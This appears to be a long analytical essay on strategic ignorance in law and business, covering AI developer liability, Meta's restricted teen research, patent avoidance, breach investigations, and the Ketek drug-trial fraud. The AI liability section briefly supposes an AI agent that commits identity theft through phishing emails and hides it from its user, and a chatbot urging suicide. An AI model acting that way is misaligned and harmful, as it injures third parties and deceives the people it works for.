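Weil thinks courts ask narrow questions about care. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or required an SUV. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to check whether a developer used the standard safety techniques, but not whether it should have released a system with poorly understood capabilities and goals. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on emergent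 behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent. If he is right, a developer's deep ignorance of its system is a strong defense against a negligence claim. He would instead apply strict liability, which already covers blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless if a substantial risk of unpredictable harm remains. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He argues that drivers aren't held liable for taking pointless trips because society accepts driving, but it has not accepted the release of dangerous AI in the same way. A developer that told a jury it could not control its own model would risk punitive damages.

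Others agree that unpredictability is a poor excuse. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) says a developer would probably still be responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls, because only the general nature of the harm has to be foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, argues that a novel or obscure path from the model to the injury should not excuse developers.

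Ramakrishnan seems right about egregious behavior, such as a chatbot urging a child to commit suicide. *Lance* supports his argument less in other cases, since hardly anyone would say that a frontier model is too harmful for anyone to use. He also concedes that judges should perhaps dismiss many negligence claims over the misuse of useful capabilities, because the threat of liability could deprive the public of their benefits. Victims in those cases would fare about as Weil expects.

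Weil's other objection to negligence concerns causation. If nobody can trace how the model produced its output, it may be very hard to show that a skipped test would have prevented the injury.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving victims. If a manufacturer gave no warning, for instance, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded one. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) concerned a woman whose doctors had prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The federal appeals court ruled that when an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Courts relaxed the rules even more for people with cancers caused by asbestos.

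In the asbestos cases, scientists already knew that asbestos caused cancer, but victims struggled to prove whose asbestos had made them ill. Courts were much less forgiving of plaintiffs in the Bendectin cases, where it was in doubt whether the drug caused birth defects at all. A family with a transcript of a chatbot encouraging a suicide is in a better position than most victims of chemicals. But courts tend to relax the requirement to prove causation only after strong proof of carelessness, so even that family may need documents from the developer.

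### Whether strict liability would encourage developers to look

Like Shavell, Weil expects strict liability to make companies look for better precautions, and he includes more interpretability research among them (*The Case for AI Liability*, 2025).

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make developers more reluctant to investigate their models. A test showing that a model can cause a certain harm is more damaging under strict liability, where the victim has to prove only causation, than under negligence, where the victim also has to prove carelessness. Knowing about a risk can still hurt a developer under strict liability, because juries can award punitive damages and tend to award more when a defendant looks culpable. He accepts that negligence discourages investigation more in some respects, and thinks any rule that makes companies pay compensation will discourage it somewhat.

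Each argument holds for different harms. Strict liability works well only where victims can prove their case without the company's help, as Wagner argued against Shavell.

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which victims often can't do this. A developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which would let anyone run the model on their own machines. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, it can log what users do. If someone uses a published model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model the attacker used. So the developer has an incentive to publish the weights, even though that makes the model easier to misuse.

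Some invented figures show how strong that incentive could be. Suppose an attack would do $1 billion of damage. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the attack has a 2% chance of happening, and victims can prove which model was responsible 80% of the time. If the weights are public, the attack has a 4% chance of happening, and victims can prove responsibility only 10% of the time. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $16 million if it keeps the model and $4 million if it publishes the weights, so publishing saves it $12 million while doubling the chance of an attack.

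Under negligence, a careful developer that keeps the model on its servers expects to pay nothing, while one that carelessly publishes the weights expects to pay $4 million. Negligence therefore favors the safer release, as Ramakrishnan says, but not by much. Publishing adds $20 million of expected damage, but the careless developer avoids most of the liability because of the lack of proof.

*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) rejects a single rule and proposes negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation for different kinds of AI harm. This approach fits the problem here because some AI harms leave clear evidence and others leave almost none.

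### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion under the safer release and $5 trillion under the more dangerous one, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer release, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care.

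He also gives a more detailed example, in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table below add the cost of each regime to the expected losses.

| Safety regime | Cost, $ million | Risk left | Developer's total under strict liability, $ million | Society's total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
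| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer stops at the basic one. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If a court would excuse a developer that had the advanced regime, the developer would spend $50 million on it, because the basic one would cost a total of $60 million. If the court required the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer would stay with the basic one.

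Insolvency also lowers the value to the developer of studying the risk. Eliminating the whole risk is worth at most $100 million to this developer and $4 billion to society, so the developer will spend too little on studying it even if no plaintiff ever sees the results.

Weil recognizes that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company. He proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been far worse. This depends on near misses being common. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages can account for a harm 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure, but that ten per catastrophe would probably be too few.

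These damages would depend on the risk the developer created, not on what it knew, so a developer could not avoid them just by remaining ignorant. But a court would need some estimate of how bad things could have been, and the developer's own risk assessments would be an obvious source. Developers could easily end up being penalized for having studied the risk after all.

### Letting the malfunction count as proof

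Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to address the difficulty of proving carelessness. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find the developer negligent without other evidence of how the company built or tested it. Courts already allow a similar inference for some accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. A malfunction might be an act that would be a crime if a person did it, a breach of clear safety expectations, or a departure from what the developer intended.

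The rule would make missing records less useful to a developer. It would raise victims' chances of winning without the company's evidence, which made testing worthwhile in the flawed product example. The company would also want records so that it could rebut the inference. The rule would not help a victim who can't prove causation.

Plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate how a company makes its decisions. This is a disadvantage of making cases easier to prove, because lawsuits are one way the public learns about those decisions. Ramakrishnan expects lawyers to keep investigating anyway, because evidence of wrongdoing increases damages, and cites the allegations of rushed testing in *Raine*.

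In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) criticizes an influential definition of a malfunction as any departure from the maker's evident intention. Developers intend a safety filter to block all harmful content, so under this definition each failure would count against them however careful they had been. He calls this a "perfection tax", and a developer could avoid it by leaving the filter out. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the system was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning. That test gives developers a reason to look for dangers, because they can't warn people about dangers they haven't found.

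Ramakrishnan does not think courts alone can remove the incentive to stay ignorant. He suggests that legislatures increase damages when a developer failed to investigate the harm it caused. He also wants regulators or independent experts to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating.

### Moving the bill between developer and user

A developer that is legally liable may not end up paying. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complains that frontier developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies. In a simple economic model, shifting responsibility this way makes no difference as long as the customers are well informed.

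Suppose an AI agent does $100 of expected harm a year to strangers for each customer who uses it, and research costing $20 per customer would reduce the harm to $40. A developer that has to pay for the harm will do the research. If customers have to pay instead, and can tell which agents have been researched this way, they will pay up to $60 more for one that has, so the developer will still do the research. But if customers can't tell, an agent without the research sells for the same price, and the developer saves $20 per customer by skipping it. A contract that moves liability to customers who can't tell the difference therefore makes ignorance profitable, even if the law originally put the liability on the developer.

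Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, for cases in which the user is innocent. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides what it has done. The bill would make the developer liable if the conduct would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Users would remain responsible for what they could foresee, so they would still have a reason to supervise their agents.

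The bill would also change who benefits from not knowing. If a developer discovered that its agent had a tendency to fraud and warned its customers, the fraud would become foreseeable to them, which could shift some of the liability to anyone who kept using the agent. A user who found the tendency by testing the agent would be in a worse legal position than one who never checked. The bill's use of the word "reasonably" limits this effect, since a court could decide that a sensible user would have checked.

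### Whether a court has to open the model

Most of these disputes are about what companies did, and courts can judge that without understanding a model's internals, just as they can judge a careless driver without explaining the driver's brain. Ramakrishnan notes that when people sue over a car's design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell the car and the overall fatality rate. Similarly, the plaintiffs' allegations of carelessness in *Raine* concern a week of testing and an executive's decision to overrule his staff.

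So a developer gains little protection in such a case from being unable to explain its model, but the law also gives it little reason to learn how the model works. In Choi's account of negligence, a reasonable developer has to know the commonly used techniques but need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. Much of interpretability is still in that category. Choi suggests that a standard based on professional custom, like the one for doctors, might suit AI better. Under that standard, if developers did not look inside their models, that shared practice would help establish that they had no duty to do so.

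Strict liability would give developers more reason to study how their systems work, if interpretability could prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Choi warns that if developers do not know how to avoid the harm, strict liability merely penalizes them. Weil concedes that developers would probably still invest too little in safety research, because each captures only a small part of the benefit.

Interpretability research can also create the kind of record that Ramakrishnan worries about. If a researcher finds a mechanism that makes a model agree with users' delusions, the finding is evidence of what the company knew, much as a failed behavioral test would be. The finding would probably be less damaging in court, at least for now, because experts could dispute what the mechanism does, while any juror could read a transcript of the failed test.

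## How fear of disclosure shapes what firms study and write down

The transcript of a failed test can hurt a company only if outsiders get hold of it. That can happen through a leak or through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over internal documents. Managers who worry about this can cancel a study or take milder steps, such as showing the results to fewer people or asking the researchers not to write them down.

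Suppose a safety study is worth $10 million to a company if the researchers circulate a written report, and $6 million if they only brief a few managers orally. The findings have a 20% chance of becoming public with the report and a 5% chance with the briefing. If disclosure would cost the company $50 million, the report has an expected value of zero (10 − 0.2 × 50), while the briefing has an expected value of $3.5 million (6 − 0.05 × 50). If disclosure would cost $150 million, both options lose money on average, and the company does best not to run the study.

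With these invented figures, the company prefers a written report until disclosure would cost about $27 million, and it gives up the research only if that cost exceeds $120 million. Moderate fear of disclosure should therefore mostly reduce what companies write down, and only severe fear should reduce what they study. The example doesn't include any penalty for a company that never did the research.

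### Meta's research on teenagers

Researchers at Meta, Instagram's owner, were studying how the app affected teenagers well before the public knew. According to one internal slide from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The Wall Street Journal published this and other findings in September 2021, using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. The company replied that the newspaper had left out the more favorable results.

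On September 15, 2021, the day after the Journal's article on Instagram, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg emailed senior colleagues Sheryl Sandberg and Nick Clegg and suggested doing less research of this kind. He wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and, according to 9to5Mac, that as far as he knew it had nobody reviewing or moderating content. He also mentioned Apple's plan to scan iCloud for child sexual abuse material, which drew a backlash and which Apple later abandoned.

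The email became public through a lawsuit in which New Mexico accuses Meta of misleading people about teenagers' safety. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research* reports that executives discussed centralizing access to sensitive studies, outsourcing them, or disbanding some of the teams. They favored centralizing, which limits who sees the research but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of it. Meta says it remains committed to transparent, industry-leading research.

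The emails show only that Meta's leaders considered doing less research. The evidence that they did less comes mainly from two former employees who testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

Cayce Savage led research on young people's safety in Meta's virtual reality (VR) products. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she said that the company assigned her a lawyer who decided what she could study, that it did not let her measure what percentage of children came to harm in VR, and that it turned down research into how many users were underage. By her account, Meta had a reason to avoid that number, because a federal privacy law would require it to remove these children once it acknowledged them, leaving fewer active users to report to shareholders.

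Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, ran a survey on VR in which 44% of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he said that Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" for the company to know. He also said that Meta had outside contractors keep reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them.

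If these accounts are accurate, Meta studied less than its own researchers wanted to. Sattizahn also testified that reviewers softened his colleagues' reports and that the company told him to erase evidence that adults had demanded sex acts from children using its headsets in Germany. MyJoyOnline reported that Meta called the claims at the center of the hearing "nonsense".

Both witnesses said the restrictions tightened after Haugen's leak. Savage believed that by 2023 she could not have published the reports she wrote in early 2022. But the leak can't explain all their complaints. According to Savage, Meta had no researcher dedicated to children's safety in VR until she took the job in 2022, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. Seven of those years came before the leak, so ordinary neglect is a better explanation for most of the delay.

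The best-known study that Meta stopped, Project Mercury, also predates the leak. In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happens when people stop using Facebook. Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta say the company ended the work after finding causal evidence of harm to users' mental health, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

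In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study was a pilot that tried and failed to get around the problem of participants' expectations. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. There is no placebo for quitting Facebook, so this is a reason to doubt the result, but a company that wanted the answer could also have tried another design. Stopping just after an unwelcome result can be evidence of strategic ignorance, though here it is not enough to rule out Meta's explanation.

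### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

Attorney-client privilege shields confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from discovery if they were made to obtain legal advice. It does not cover advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. Judges disagree about whether this exception applies to advice from Meta's lawyers.

The District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer protection law in 2023. Meta turned over four documents in discovery and later took them back, claiming privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected that claim in October 2025 in the *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The documents were messages among researchers from 2022 and 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of related lawsuits.

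In two of the four, the researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove material showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. The third is therefore evidence about what Meta studied, while the others are mostly evidence about what it wrote down or circulated. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct.

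Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In January 2026, two California courts considered the same documents and upheld the privilege. One was the federal court handling the related lawsuits, as Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. That court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had refused to consider, and it found that the versions from both before and after the lawyers' advice still existed.

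Business groups took Meta's side in the District. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that this kind of advice is routine. Lawyers often tell employees not to present speculation as the company's conclusion, for example, and an opponent in court could easily misuse a careless sentence. This argument is a fair defense of editing a report but a weaker defense of blocking a study. The District's court of appeals let the order stand in July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That standard is hard for a challenger to meet, so the ruling doesn't settle which judges were right.

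The California state court's reasoning matters most for strategic ignorance because it held that lawyers' advice about the direction of a client's future research is privileged, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that rule, a company whose lawyers talk it out of a study can keep the conversation secret, although plaintiffs can still point out that the research is missing.

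### The settlements of 2026

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion (Clausen and Fernandez, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, 2026) and add child-safety measures to end a federal trial in Oakland and settle the claims of 47 states. The deal came before Zuckerberg's expected testimony to the jury, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

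Meta also settled with individual users. It reached a deal with a teenager during a trial in October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). It also settled a case due for trial in November, in which two plaintiffs accused Meta and Snap of designing addictive products (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*).

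It is hard to say how much the internal research contributed to these sums, because a settlement does not include a ruling on the evidence. The research clearly helped plaintiffs make their accusations. The school districts cited Project Mercury, and New Mexico had Zuckerberg's email about Apple. But much of this evidence is damaging because it suggests that Meta found a problem and then hid it. Another company could conclude that it should act on its findings, or that it should never start the research.

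### Engineers who don't read patents

While Meta imposed its restrictions in response to particular scandals and lawsuits, the technology industry has a long-standing habit of avoiding reading other companies' patents. In *Ignoring Patents*, Lemley (2008) wrote that companies and their lawyers tell engineers not to read patents when they start their research, and that "virtually everyone does it".

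In the United States, knowing about a patent can increase the damages a company owes for infringing it. The company has to pay even if it had never heard of the patent, but judges can increase the damages up to threefold. They generally do so only if the infringement was willful, which normally requires that the company knew about the patent before the lawsuit.

Courts have changed the meaning of "willful" patent infringement twice since the 1980s. In 1983, the federal appeals court for patents ruled that a company with actual notice of a patent had a duty to find out whether it was infringing, which usually meant paying for a lawyer's opinion. In 2007, the court dropped that duty and required proof that the company had acted despite an objectively high risk of infringement. Companies could then avoid multiplied damages with any reasonable defense, even one their lawyers thought of after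 the lawsuit began. The Supreme Court rejected this test in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016) and told judges to reserve higher damages for egregious conduct, so what the company knew at the time matters more again.

Sandrik (2021), in *An Empirical Study*, examined 260 court decisions from 2010 to 2020 on whether patent infringement was willful. Judges increased damages in 70 of them and fully tripled damages in 16. The share of decisions finding willful infringement rose by about 28 percentage points after *Halo*, with no statistically significant rise in how often judges then increased damages. Judges never increased damages when they found that the defendant had acted in good faith. Sandrik concludes that companies don't need to keep their engineers away from patents.

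A rough calculation supports her. The median award is about $10 million, so tripling it adds $20 million. If reading a patent raised the chance of tripling from zero to 6%, the rate in her data, it would add $1.2 million to the expected cost of infringing. Reading would still save money if it helped the company avoid infringing more than about 11% of the time. This leaves out smaller increases in damages, the cost of searching, and the pressure that the threat of triple damages creates in settlement talks. The 6% may also be too low for companies that do read patents, since many defendants in her data had probably followed the usual advice not to.

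The practice seems less universal than Lemley suggested. Stanford Law School reports that 37% of electronics and software researchers surveyed by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a professor there, said they had been instructed not to read patents. Worry about willful infringement was less common in biotechnology and chemistry. Some companies may also ignore patents because there are too many and they are hard to understand.

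A formal policy of not reading patents may backfire. In 2019, a federal judge in Texas let a case against the electronics maker HTC go ahead on the theory that such a policy was willful blindness. In another case, the same court held that Motorola's alleged use of a similar policy was not enough by itself to show willful blindness, because nothing suggested that Motorola believed it was probably infringing (Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages*). The second ruling fits better with the Supreme Court's test, which requires that belief.

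### Breach investigations without a report

When hackers break into a company's computers, the company often hires a lawyer, who then hires the technical investigators. This is partly so that the investigators' work is covered by privilege, or by a related protection for material prepared for a lawsuit. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about how this works in practice for their paper *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*.

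None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. Many blamed a 2020 ruling that Capital One had to hand over the report on its breach. One lawyer estimated that about three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before the ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards. One investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of investigations, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

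The interviewees were not a random sample, so these figures are only a rough guide to the industry. But some law firms give the same advice openly. Akin Gump's *Protecting Privilege* tells companies to consider sharing the findings orally instead of in a written report. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) repeats two other lawyers' warning to assume that privilege won't cover any communications with the investigators.

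Many of the lawyers thought an oral briefing was enough. Some added that investigators' written recommendations are often boilerplate, or advertisements for further services. Most of the investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needs to block. Without a report, technical staff also find it harder to persuade managers to pay for repairs, and when employees leave, the company loses what they learned. Companies whose security was especially poor most need a report but are the least likely to get one.

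These companies still investigate, since they have to get the hackers out, but they lose the record. The evidence on security tests before a breach is similar. Courts rarely treat those tests as privileged, but most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this discouraged testing more in theory than in practice, because preventing a breach is worth much more to a company than avoiding a bad document. Instead, some lawyers toned down the reports or left them as drafts. One removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language".

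### Privileged tests and unpublished findings at AI companies

Some American lawyers advise AI developers to have outside counsel commission their red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, in the hope that privilege will cover the results. Court rulings on security tests suggest this will often fail. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross had its lawyers supervise its technology audits, but after a breach in 2015 a court ruled that the audits were a normal part of its business and so not privileged. Developers routinely test major models before release, so the same reasoning would probably apply to those tests. A developer would have a better claim to privilege if a test's only purpose were to help a lawyer decide whether a model complied with a particular law.

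Privilege also makes a test less useful as a defense. A company that discloses part of a privileged communication to gain an advantage in court can lose privilege over the rest, as Williams explained in the Meta case. In *Raine*, OpenAI answered that GPT-4o had passed its safety testing, a defense that would be hard to make while keeping those tests secret. A developer that expects to need evidence that it took care has good reason to leave lawyers out of ordinary testing.

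Reports about AI companies are mostly about what the companies publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. People there told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to release innovations that rivals could use, or results that made its Gemini models look bad by comparison. DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

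In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. OpenAI said it had expanded the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

Neither report shows that the companies did less research. DeepMind's wish to keep ideas from competitors would also explain much of its policy, though not a reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons. Researchers who expect a company to block their papers may eventually choose safer topics, but that change is harder to detect than a delayed paper. There is also evidence on the other side, since Anthropic published its August 2026 risk assessment even though it had become less confident in the result.

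## How drug makers, doctors and regulators gain from not knowing

Meta could stop a study of its users whenever it liked, but a drug maker usually can't sell a new drug until a regulator has seen the results of clinical trials. The drug maker can still avoid finding out whether those trials are any good, and the regulator may have its own reasons not to ask. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, her study of the antibiotic Ketek, McGoey argues that manufacturers, regulators and physicians often compete over who can claim to know the least about a drug.

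### The Ketek safety trial

The drug company Aventis applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in February 2000 to sell Ketek for respiratory infections. Ketek might have caused two serious liver problems in earlier trials, so in June 2001 the FDA asked for a large safety study in ordinary medical practice. Aventis enrolled more than 24,000 patients at 1,824 sites in under four months, according to a letter to the FDA from the Senate Finance Committee (2006).

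Aventis designed the trial, Study 3014, to have a 95% chance of detecting any side effect that strikes at least one patient in 4,000. If *n* patients take a drug and each has a small chance *r* of a side effect, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 1 − e^(−*nr*). Roughly 12,000 patients took Ketek, and the rest took an older antibiotic. For a side effect that strikes one patient in 4,000, *nr* is therefore 3 and the chance is 95%. For one that strikes one patient in 100,000, the chance drops to 11%, so the trial could easily have missed a very rare liver injury even if it had been flawless.

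Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407 patients in this trial, about eight times the recommended maximum. Aventis paid $400 for each. Witnesses in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008) said that she enrolled her entire staff, as well as drug company sales representatives who lent her their names to keep her business. She registered patients through an automated phone system, sometimes one every 50 to 70 seconds, and each call triggered another payment. She pleaded guilty to fraud in October 2003 and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. The court treated Aventis as her victim and ordered her to repay the company.

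### What Aventis and the FDA knew

Aventis had plenty of warning about the site before it sent the data to the FDA. One of its own auditors visited in January 2002 and reported that he was not comfortable with the site. A month later Ann Marie Cisneros of PPD, the contractor monitoring the trial, found a discrepancy in every consent form she checked and thought one was a blatant forgery. Her colleagues suspected that the site had split single blood samples among several patients. PPD told Aventis about these concerns in a conference call on March 4.

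Aventis had a statistician check whether the blood results were suspiciously alike. He lacked the data for the analysis he preferred, compared the site with one other, and found nothing conclusive. The company accepted the explanation that Kirkman-Campbell saw patients during the day and registered them in batches at lunch. It dealt with the altered forms by having her sign memos about them, and the alleged forgery was no longer discussed. In July Aventis submitted the trial, including her 407 patients, with a statement that it had followed good clinical practice, the standard for running trials. A manager later told an FDA agent that 18 of the trial's doctors had significant problems with that standard.

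The FDA learned a lot about the trial once it looked into it. In August 2002, one official noticed that only about 23% of the patients had reported side effects, compared with about 50% in earlier trials. Inspectors went to Gadsden in October, and the agency opened a criminal investigation of Kirkman-Campbell the same month. By December, inspectors had found similar problems at the second-largest site, and another official wrote that the trial's validity was "growing more suspect by the day".

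This underreporting could have distorted the results more than Kirkman-Campbell did, since her patients made up less than 2% of the total. If doctors everywhere had also missed half the serious cases, the trial's chance of detecting a one-in-4,000 side effect would have fallen from 95% to 78%. The actual drop was probably smaller, because doctors are less likely to overlook liver failure than a headache.

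Outside advisers were due to vote on Ketek on January 8, 2003. Six days earlier, the leader of the review team asked how much to tell them about the trial's problems. The office director replied that he didn't think spending time on these issues would be "productive". The FDA presented the trial with Kirkman-Campbell's data still in it, although the reviewers had decided in November to take it out. The advisers voted to approve the drug, 11 to 1 for pneumonia and sinusitis and 8 to 4 for bronchitis. When the Senate Finance Committee wrote to the advisers in 2006, seven replied. Five had not known about the problems until that year, and two said they would have voted differently.

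The FDA then asked Aventis for more information and inspected the company. On March 25, 2004, FDA investigators concluded that the trial involved "multiple instances of fraud" and that they could not vouch for the data from any site, according to *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office. The agency approved Ketek for all three uses a week later. It said it had disregarded the trial and relied on other evidence, including reports from countries where Ketek was already on sale.

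David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, objected that the foreign data were too weak to reveal acute liver failure. According to The Pump Handle (2006), he accused the agency of treating the absence of a signal as confirmation that the drug was safe. If a hypothetical drug caused liver failure in one patient in 100,000 and doctors reported one case in ten, a million patients would produce one report on average, with a 37% chance of none.

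In January 2006 a medical journal published three cases of severe liver damage in patients who had taken the antibiotic Ketek. According to *Hypersensitivity reactions to non beta-lactam antimicrobial agents*, one patient recovered, one needed a transplant and one died. The manufacturer strengthened the drug's warnings that June. The FDA later removed its approval for sinusitis and bronchitis and added a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind. The manufacturer eventually withdrew Ketek from the American market, according to *Analyzing the Mechanisms Behind Macrolide Antibiotic-Induced Liver Injury*.

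### Who could claim to know the least

Three organizations involved in running the trial had been warned about Kirkman-Campbell, but none told the FDA. At the House hearing, each gave a reason that could have been true. Paul Chew, an executive at Aventis's successor, Sanofi-Aventis, said that Aventis had been unable to confirm fraud and lacked the tools of a criminal investigator. PPD's chief executive said that its contract gave it no authority to report a doctor to the FDA. The chief executive of Copernicus, the ethics board responsible for protecting the patients, said that an employee had made a note of Cisneros's call but never passed it on.

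The reporting rules made it easier for companies to stay silent about suspected fraud. Douglas Loveland, the FDA agent who investigated Aventis, could find no written duty to report a mere suspicion. But a company that dismissed a doctor from a trial for breaking the rules did have to notify the agency. This slightly discouraged companies from finding out about fraud, because dismissing the doctor would draw the FDA's attention and retraining the doctor would not.

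In an email, Loveland described Aventis's conduct as an extreme form of "willful blindness," but he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knew the data were false when it submitted them. Aventis had an answer to each individual allegation. Loveland would have liked to use a strict liability offense, which requires no proof of knowledge, but the one that covered false reports to the FDA applied only to medical devices.

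By saying that the bad data had not influenced it, the FDA also made it harder to punish Aventis, which had supplied the data. In declining to prosecute, the US attorney wrote that a conviction was highly unlikely because the agency had not relied on the trial and had approved Ketek while the fraud investigation was under way. The FDA did send the company a warning letter in October 2007, accusing it of knowingly submitting unreliable data. The company denied this (Barnes, 2007, *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud*).

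### Fraud and limited resources

A less sinister reading of the case is that a dishonest doctor wanted money, the company ran the trial too fast to supervise it, and the regulator was short of staff. Aventis made more than 165 phone calls to Kirkman-Campbell's site, by Chew's count. Loveland himself thought the company's process was so poor that it could have led people to the wrong conclusion. Another agent, Robert West, wanted the FDA to inspect more sites, but heard secondhand that its drug center had declined for lack of money and staff. FDA managers also believed they could not legally discuss an active criminal investigation with their advisers. The office director said he had expected the advisers to be more critical of Ketek than they were.

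Aventis could have discovered the fraud with reasonable effort, by phoning some of the patients or asking the FDA for help, so it meets the first condition for strategic ignorance. It probably also meets the second, because it benefited from not finding out. Dropping 407 patients would barely have weakened the trial, but it would have raised questions about the other sites and perhaps delayed the approval.

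The best evidence on the third condition, that this benefit influenced Aventis's choice, is the study director's statement to Loveland that the data would go to the FDA unless there was reasonable proof of fraud. A company with that rule benefits more from a weak investigation than from a thorough one. The charge against Aventis is plausible but unproven, because the company could have adopted the rule out of carelessness, and its efforts to correct problems at the site are some evidence against a plan to stay ignorant.

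The case against the FDA is weaker. It knew about the fraud, so keeping it from the advisers was secrecy rather than ignorance. It did not know how far the problems extended beyond the sites it had inspected. West thought that finding out would not have cost much, but there is no evidence that anyone turned him down to avoid the answer, and the agency later rejected the whole trial. A more modest version of McGoey's argument still holds, in which ignorance was useful to the company and the agency afterwards, whether or not anyone had planned it.

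### Why a regulator may prefer not to find out

Before approving a drug, a regulator can ask for more evidence at the company's expense. After approval, any danger the regulator finds is also evidence that it made a mistake. Suppose an approved drug has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous. If the regulator investigates and finds the danger, the embarrassment does it 10 units of harm. If it waits and the drug is dangerous, outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out, and the scandal would do the regulator 20 units of harm. The expected harm to the regulator is 2 units if it investigates and 1.2 if it waits, so it has an incentive to wait even though waiting is worse for patients.

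These figures are invented, and they leave out any credit the agency gets for catching a problem early. Waiting also becomes the worse option if outsiders would discover more than half of the dangers. The agency therefore has more reason to look first when independent researchers can study a drug after approval.

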